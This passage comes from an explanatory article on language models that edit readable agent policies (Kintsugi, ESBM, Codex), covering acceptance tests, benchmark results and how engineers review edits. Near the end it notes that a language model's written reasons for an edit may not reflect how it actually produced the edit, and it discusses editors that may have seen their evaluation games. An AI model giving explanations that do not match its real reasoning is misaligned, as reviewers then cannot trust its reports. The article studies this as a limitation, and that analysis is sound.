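5. Test the edited policy on tasks like the one that failed (the focused tests) and on tasks that the policy could already do (the protected tests).
6. Keep the edit if it passes. Otherwise, restore the old version and log the rejected edit.

The new rule opens the cabinet if the task involves putting an object somewhere, the agent is holding that object at the right place, and the door there is closed. A rule to open every container would also fix the failure, but Cao and colleagues point out that it could waste steps or produce invalid actions at containers that don't open.

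To pass step 5, an edit must not lower the success rate on the protected tests. It must also either raise the success rate on the focused tests, or leave that rate unchanged and improve a measure chosen in advance, such as the number of invalid actions.

The editor in the main ALFWorld experiment was OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It started without any policy rules and needed three rounds of edits to solve all 134 games.

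| Round | Edits | New ability | Games solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | None | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | Find, carry and put down objects | 41 |
| 2 | 2 | Look at an object under a lamp | 59 |
| 3 | 3 | Clean, heat and cool objects | 134 |

After each round, the rules still solved every kind of task that earlier rounds had solved. The finished rules worked better when the program ran them than when a language model interpreted them. GPT-4o, an older model, solved 50% of the games with the knowledge base in its prompt and 97.8% when it could look up individual entries.

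### What the tests guarantee

Cao and colleagues prove three propositions about these edits. An accepted edit leaves the knowledge base correctly formatted. It doesn't lower the success rate on its protected tests, and it improves its focused tests in one of the two permitted ways. A rejected edit leaves the policy unchanged. The proofs are short because they mostly restate the conditions for accepting an edit. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs don't show how the policy will behave outside the tests.

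The guarantee is incomplete even within the tests. The success rate is an average, so an edit can pass while breaking one protected game if it fixes another. Each edit also has its own set of protected tests, so a later edit could break the cabinet rule and still pass if its set contains no closed cabinets.

The proofs also assume that repeating a test gives the same result. Suppose an edit lowers the true success rate on protected tasks from 90% to 85% in a random environment. If the system tests the old and new versions on 50 separate episodes each, the edit still passes about 27% of the time. An edit that changes nothing fails about 43% of the time.

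The paper gives a full count of the proposed edits for an ALFWorld run with GPT-4o as the editor. Every test in that run used the same 134 games as the final evaluation, so the perfect final score shows that the edits worked for those games, but not that the policy would work on new ones.

The system accepted all ten edits in that run. The first nine filled gaps that the test program had listed, but the agent still solved no games. The tenth edit raised the number of solved games from 0 to 134. During the first nine edits, a reviewer could not tell from the success rate whether the edits were right.

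People have to decide what counts as progress. In ALFWorld, an edit counted if it filled a listed gap. In a simulation where a robot arm has to hang a tool on a frame, the system rejected edits that improved the tool's position but never completed the task. People also have to describe the sensors, the available actions and the test for success. When that description left out the high-level steps of a policy, GPT-4o kept proposing badly formatted or overly narrow rules and never produced a working policy.

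The main experiments build policies for environments that don't change. After a change, the protected tests could be out of date. For example, NovGrid's door might start opening with the blue key instead of the yellow one. If the protected tests still use the old lock, an edit that switches to the blue key fails them, and the system rejects the correct repair. If engineers update the tests to the new lock, the edit passes, but nothing protects the yellow-key behaviour any more, which the agent would need if the old lock came back.

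### Rules that also make predictions

A policy can pass its tests for the wrong reasons, as SYMPOL's wall-following tree did. Shindo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Explicit Behavioral Models with Adaptive Questions and World-Model Probes*, try to prevent this by testing what the policy's written knowledge predicts as well as how many points it scores. Their Explicit Symbolic Behavioral Model, or ESBM, has four main parts that a language model can edit:

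- Predicates, such as "oxygen is low".
- Weighted rules. The agent adds up the weights of the rules that apply for each action and takes the action with the highest total.
- Options, which are short procedures with a fixed maximum length, such as a route to a ladder.
- Mechanism memory, a list of predictions about what actions will do to objects, points and lives.

The weights make the effect of an edit harder to see than in Kintsugi's ordered rules. Suppose a submarine has one rule with a weight of 3 for surfacing when oxygen is low, and two rules with a weight of 2 each for firing at enemies. If all three apply, firing wins 4 to 3 and the submarine may run out of oxygen. Raising the surfacing rule's weight to 5 fixes this, but it also changes the decision in every other low-oxygen state where the weights of the rules for some other action add up to between 3 and 5.

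After each round of play, a component called the challenger writes questions about the game, concentrating on recent failures. A separate component answers them using only selected contents of the ESBM and recordings of play. An answer counts only if it is correct and the evidence supports it.

The challenger also designs active probes. For each one, the system saves the game state, runs a short sequence of actions in the real game, and has the mechanism memory predict the result. Some sequences change one or two of the agent's earlier actions, so the mechanism memory can't pass by describing only what has already happened.

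The system then compares the edited model with the old one on four measures: game score, correct and supported answers, predictions of recorded play, and predictions in active probes. If ΔV is the change in a measure, the usual rule accepts an edit when

ΔV ≥ τ for at least one measure, and ΔV ≥ −ρ for every measure

where τ is the smallest improvement that counts and ρ is the largest decline allowed. Each measure has its own τ and ρ. There are two exceptions. The system can accept an edit that corrects a confirmed error in the mechanism memory, provided the policy still works. It can also accept an edit that improves the predictions in a separate set of probes, as long as the old model isn't at least as good on all four measures and better on one.

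This is more permissive than Kintsugi's rule, which allows no decline on the protected tests. Small losses could therefore accumulate. If the tolerance allowed each edit to lower the game score by 2%, ten edits could lower it by about 18%.

ESBM averaged 11,716 points in Seaquest, compared with 524 for PPO under the same conditions. It also scored far more than NUDGE and BlendRL, although their scores come from separate evaluations. A version that judged edits only by game score reached 8,442. The gap between the two versions is smaller than ESBM's standard deviation of 3,715, so the questions and probes may not have caused it.

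The mechanism memory was much less reliable than one would expect from the scores. In active probes, it scored 0.61 out of 1 in Kangaroo, 0.55 in Seaquest and 0.38 in King Kong, another climbing game. A decision tree trained on the same data did worse, scoring 0.21, 0.17 and 0.14, but a person who relied on the memory's written predictions to judge an untried action would still often be wrong.

### Faster monkeys and less oxygen

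Shindo and colleagues tested how ESBM recovers from a change in each of the three games. The monkeys in Kangaroo and the bombs in King Kong moved faster, and oxygen in Seaquest ran out sooner. ESBM and PPO each had 20,000 frames of play per run to adapt, with five runs per game.

The table gives scores as a share of each method's score in the original game. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of lost points that each method regained.

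| Change | Method | Before updating | After updating | Loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster monkeys | PPO | 0.54 | 0.66 | 26% |
| | ESBM | 0.71 | 0.94 | 79% |
| Less oxygen | PPO | 0.46 | 0.60 | 26% |
| | ESBM | 0.65 | 0.90 | 71% |
| Faster bombs | PPO | 0.38 | 0.53 | 24% |
| | ESBM | 0.61 | 0.86 | 64% |

Before updating, ESBM lost a smaller share of its score in every game, which indicates greater robustness. After updating, it also regained more of what it lost. This is one of the few experiments that report both robustness and recovery for a readable policy.

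However, the short adaptation period of 20,000 frames puts PPO at a disadvantage. The neural Atari agents in the NEXUS experiments trained for 200 million frames, which is 10,000 times as long. We would expect PPO to recover very little in so few frames, so the test doesn't show which method would score higher after longer training.

The paper also doesn't say whether the 20,000 frames include the games used to test candidate edits. Those games could matter a lot, because a single one can last 20,000 frames. The active probes work only if the system can save and reload the game, which it couldn't do with a physical robot.

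The recovery scores are reported without any measure of how much they varied between runs. The original Seaquest scores varied a lot. If the Seaquest scores after the change varied as much, the improvement from 0.65 to 0.90 would be only about 1.6 times its standard error, but similar results in three games make chance a less likely explanation.

The main question was whether explicit knowledge of the game's mechanics helps a policy recover, and the experiments don't answer it. In the original games, the researchers compared ESBM with the version that judges edits only by score, but they didn't repeat the comparison in the altered games. Having a language model edit the rules might therefore be enough to explain the faster recovery, even without the questions and predictions.

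### Whole programs from source code

An editor could read a game's mechanics in its code instead of guessing them and testing the guesses. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, gave a coding agent the source code of an environment and asked it to write a policy. They used OpenAI's Codex with the model GPT-6 Astra. Codex could test its programs for up to 1,600 episodes per task and revise them any number of times. The finished program then ran by itself, with the same observations as the neural agents in the comparison.

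WorldCloner had to learn its rules about keys and doors from experience, whereas Codex started with a complete set. In DoorKey, where the agent has to fetch a key and open a door, Codex reached the target of 80% success after 1,789 steps of trial runs, while DreamerV3 needed 400,000. Codex's final programs for all four grid-world tasks succeeded in every episode.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment without giving Codex the source code, so it relied on task descriptions and trial runs. Access to the code improved the average score in eight of the 16 tasks, lowered it in three and made no difference in five.

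Some revisions were as small as Kintsugi's. One program for BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot, let the body get ahead of the supporting foot, and the robot fell. Codex lowered a speed threshold from 0.29 to 0.22 in two rules, so the robot could change legs sooner. In the paper's example, the robot then stayed upright for the full 1,600 steps.

### One revision without a trial

The researchers then changed the tasks and let Codex revise each program once. Codex received the old program, the source code, and a description of the old and new settings. It couldn't run the environment, see scores, or run the program on made-up inputs.

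The table shows the average percentage of episodes that the programs completed or won. The grid-world programs normally see a 7×7 area. The last six rows are battles in the video game StarCraft II, where each unit normally sees others within 9 map units. Stalkers shoot from a distance, and Zealots fight at close range.

| Task | Change | Old program | Revised program |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 5×5 view | 0% | 100% |
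| Finding a goal in four rooms | 5×5 view | 1% | 98.67% |
| Avoiding moving obstacles | 5×5 view | 0% | 100% |
| Avoiding moving obstacles | 16×16 grid instead of 8×8 | 83.67% | 100% |
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots against 3 and 6 | Sight reduced to 5 | 5.67% | 34% |
| 8 marines against 9 | Sight increased to 15 | 97.67% | 71.33% |
| 8 marines against 9 | Sight reduced to 5 | 4% | 1.67% |
| 8 marines against 9 | Now 10 against 11 | Couldn't run | 94.33% |
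| 8 marines against 9 | Now 5 against 6 | Couldn't run | 13.67% |
| 8 marines against 9 | Now 27 against 30 | Couldn't run | 0% |

The results with the 5×5 view look dramatic partly because the old programs failed simply by looking up squares at the wrong positions. A program receives its view as a list of numbers. If the list runs row by row and the agent stands in the middle of the bottom row, the square in front of it is number 39 in a 7×7 view and number 18 in a 5×5 view. A program that looks up square 39 in a list of 25 squares can't work, even if its strategy is still good. Codex mostly had to correct these positions, which the source code specifies exactly.

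Changing the sight range in StarCraft doesn't alter the format, so the old programs still run, but they may need a new strategy when they have less information. QMIX, a neural method for teams, won 95% of its battles with a sight range of 5, so the marines could still have won. Marines can shoot targets up to 6 units away, so some of the enemies in range were missing from the list of visible units. However, each marine still received a list of legal attacks, which showed when a hidden enemy was in range, and a revised program could have used this.

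With the wider sight range, the old program worked best unchanged. Its win rate rose from about 85% to 98%, then fell to 71% after the revision. A tester who played twenty battles with each version would have detected the drop about 99% of the time, and Kintsugi's rule for accepting edits would then have kept the old program.

### What the source code gives away

These tests cover only revision, one of the four steps in adapting to a change. Codex reads about the change and the new setting in the prompt, so it doesn't have to detect anything, and it isn't allowed to test its revision by running it. The results therefore don't show how a coding agent would respond to a late stop or a falling score with no explanation.

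The source code also removes most of the uncertainty. For our car on the wet road, it would contain the friction coefficient, so Codex could read the new value, calculate the stopping distance and change the rule before the car had braked once. A real road has no source code, so an engineer would have to measure the friction and keep the simulator up to date. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a mismatch between the code and the real environment could make the policies unreliable.

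The method suits software systems, where the people who change the environment can provide the new code. It is less suited to a problem like motor wear, because nobody records the amount of wear.

### Programs for walking robots

Walking and running were harder for the coding agent. In one set of tests, Codex wrote controllers for three simulated robots from recorded data, without trial runs. On a scale where 100 is roughly expert level, its programs averaged 59.9 over nine sets of recordings, compared with 80.6 for the best neural method.

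The results depended heavily on the recordings. When these included expert demonstrations, the programs for two of the robots, Hopper and Walker2d, scored 105.6 and 107.1, close to the best neural methods. When the recordings came from an agent that was still learning, the programs for the same robots scored 25.5 and 17.4, while the best neural methods scored 95.0 and 81.8.

One Walker2d controller imitated recorded actions more accurately than a simpler controller but didn't keep the robot walking once its own actions determined the next state. Codex chose it because it predicted the recorded actions well in states where the recorded robot went on to do well. Its error in these states was 0.073, compared with 0.086 for the simpler controller. When the researchers ran it, it scored 3.72, and the robot ended behind its starting point in at least 67 of 100 episodes.

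These tests measure how well Codex builds a policy from data, not how well it revises one after a change. They still suggest that revising a walking controller without trial runs would be risky. Even with trial runs, a BipedalWalker program needed about 530,000 steps to reach its target, almost as many as PPO's 633,000.

The programs for these robots are also less readable than those for the grid worlds. One Hopper controller chooses its actions by comparing the current state with 48,000 recorded examples. Even if the code is short, a person can't work out the robot's next movement by reading it, because the examples determine most of its behaviour.

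### Readable code from an unreadable editor

The StarCraft programs are ordinary code with named conditions, so their decisions are easier to trace. In one of them, a Stalker retreats if the nearest enemy Zealot is within 2.8 map units, or within 5.7 units just after the Stalker has fired. The allied Zealots attack the visible enemy Stalker with the lowest value of

0.2 × health + 0.1 × shield + 2 × distance

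where health and shield are fractions of their maximum and distance is a fraction of 9 map units. A reader can work out from this that an enemy at full health ranks level with a nearly dead one that is about 0.9 units further away. The formula doesn't show why the weight on health is 0.2 instead of 0.5, and nobody can look up the reason in the language model.

Reading the code can still reveal what would break it. With a sight range of 5, a Stalker can't see an enemy 5.5 units away, so part of the 5.7-unit rule stops working. The published code also applies both rules only if an observation contains exactly 136 numbers, a check it uses to identify this battle. If extra units made the observation longer, the rules would switch off even if the rest of the program still ran. An engineer who knew the number of units might change could spot this problem in advance.

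Kintsugi's edits include a written reason and an expected effect, which help a reviewer find the relevant tests. The language model writes these too, and they may not describe how it arrived at the edit. Explanations of neural policies have the same weakness, but a reviewer of a Kintsugi edit can ignore the explanation and judge the rule that actually runs.

Errors in a plausible rule can also be easy to miss. The early NEXUS draft that miscounted the divers aboard the submarine looked sensible, and only someone who knew the game would have noticed the error.

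### Reviewing the edits

Even a small edit can take time to check. Kintsugi's cabinet rule has four conditions, and its effect depends on its place in the priority list. If the rule is too low, a rule above it may apply first and the cabinet stays closed. If a broad rule is too high, it can take over situations that other rules handled well. The reviewer therefore has to read the surrounding rules too, and the list gets longer with each addition. A knowledge base for one family of robot tasks, picking up objects and putting them down, took 27 edits.

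Neither Kintsugi's criterion for accepting edits nor ESBM's penalizes length. Both also make it hard to remove old rules that no longer affect any decision. Deleting such a rule would make the policy easier to read but would not improve any test result, so Kintsugi would reject the deletion, and so would ESBM's usual criterion. Engineers could fix this by counting a shorter policy as an improvement when all the test results stay the same.

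Whole-program revisions are harder to review because they can change every line that reads an observation. The revision of the marines' policy for the wider sight range lowered the win rate by 26 percentage points, despite a clear description of the change and access to the exact source code. A person comparing the two versions might well have preferred the new one because it was written for the new sight range.

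Human review may also cost more than having a language model write the code. Zhang and colleagues estimate that Codex's work on a policy cost about $0.91 for a grid-world task and $17 for a StarCraft battle. An hour of an engineer's time would usually cost more than either. If edits are this cheap, engineers may be tempted to rely on the tests alone.

The tests need review as well. Someone has to decide which old abilities to protect, and check whether changes in the environment have made any tests obsolete and whether the editor has already seen the games used to evaluate it. Engineers could keep some games hidden from the editor and use them only for the final check. They could also measure how well reviewers catch bad edits by mixing known mistakes, such as the faulty diver count, into the edits they receive.
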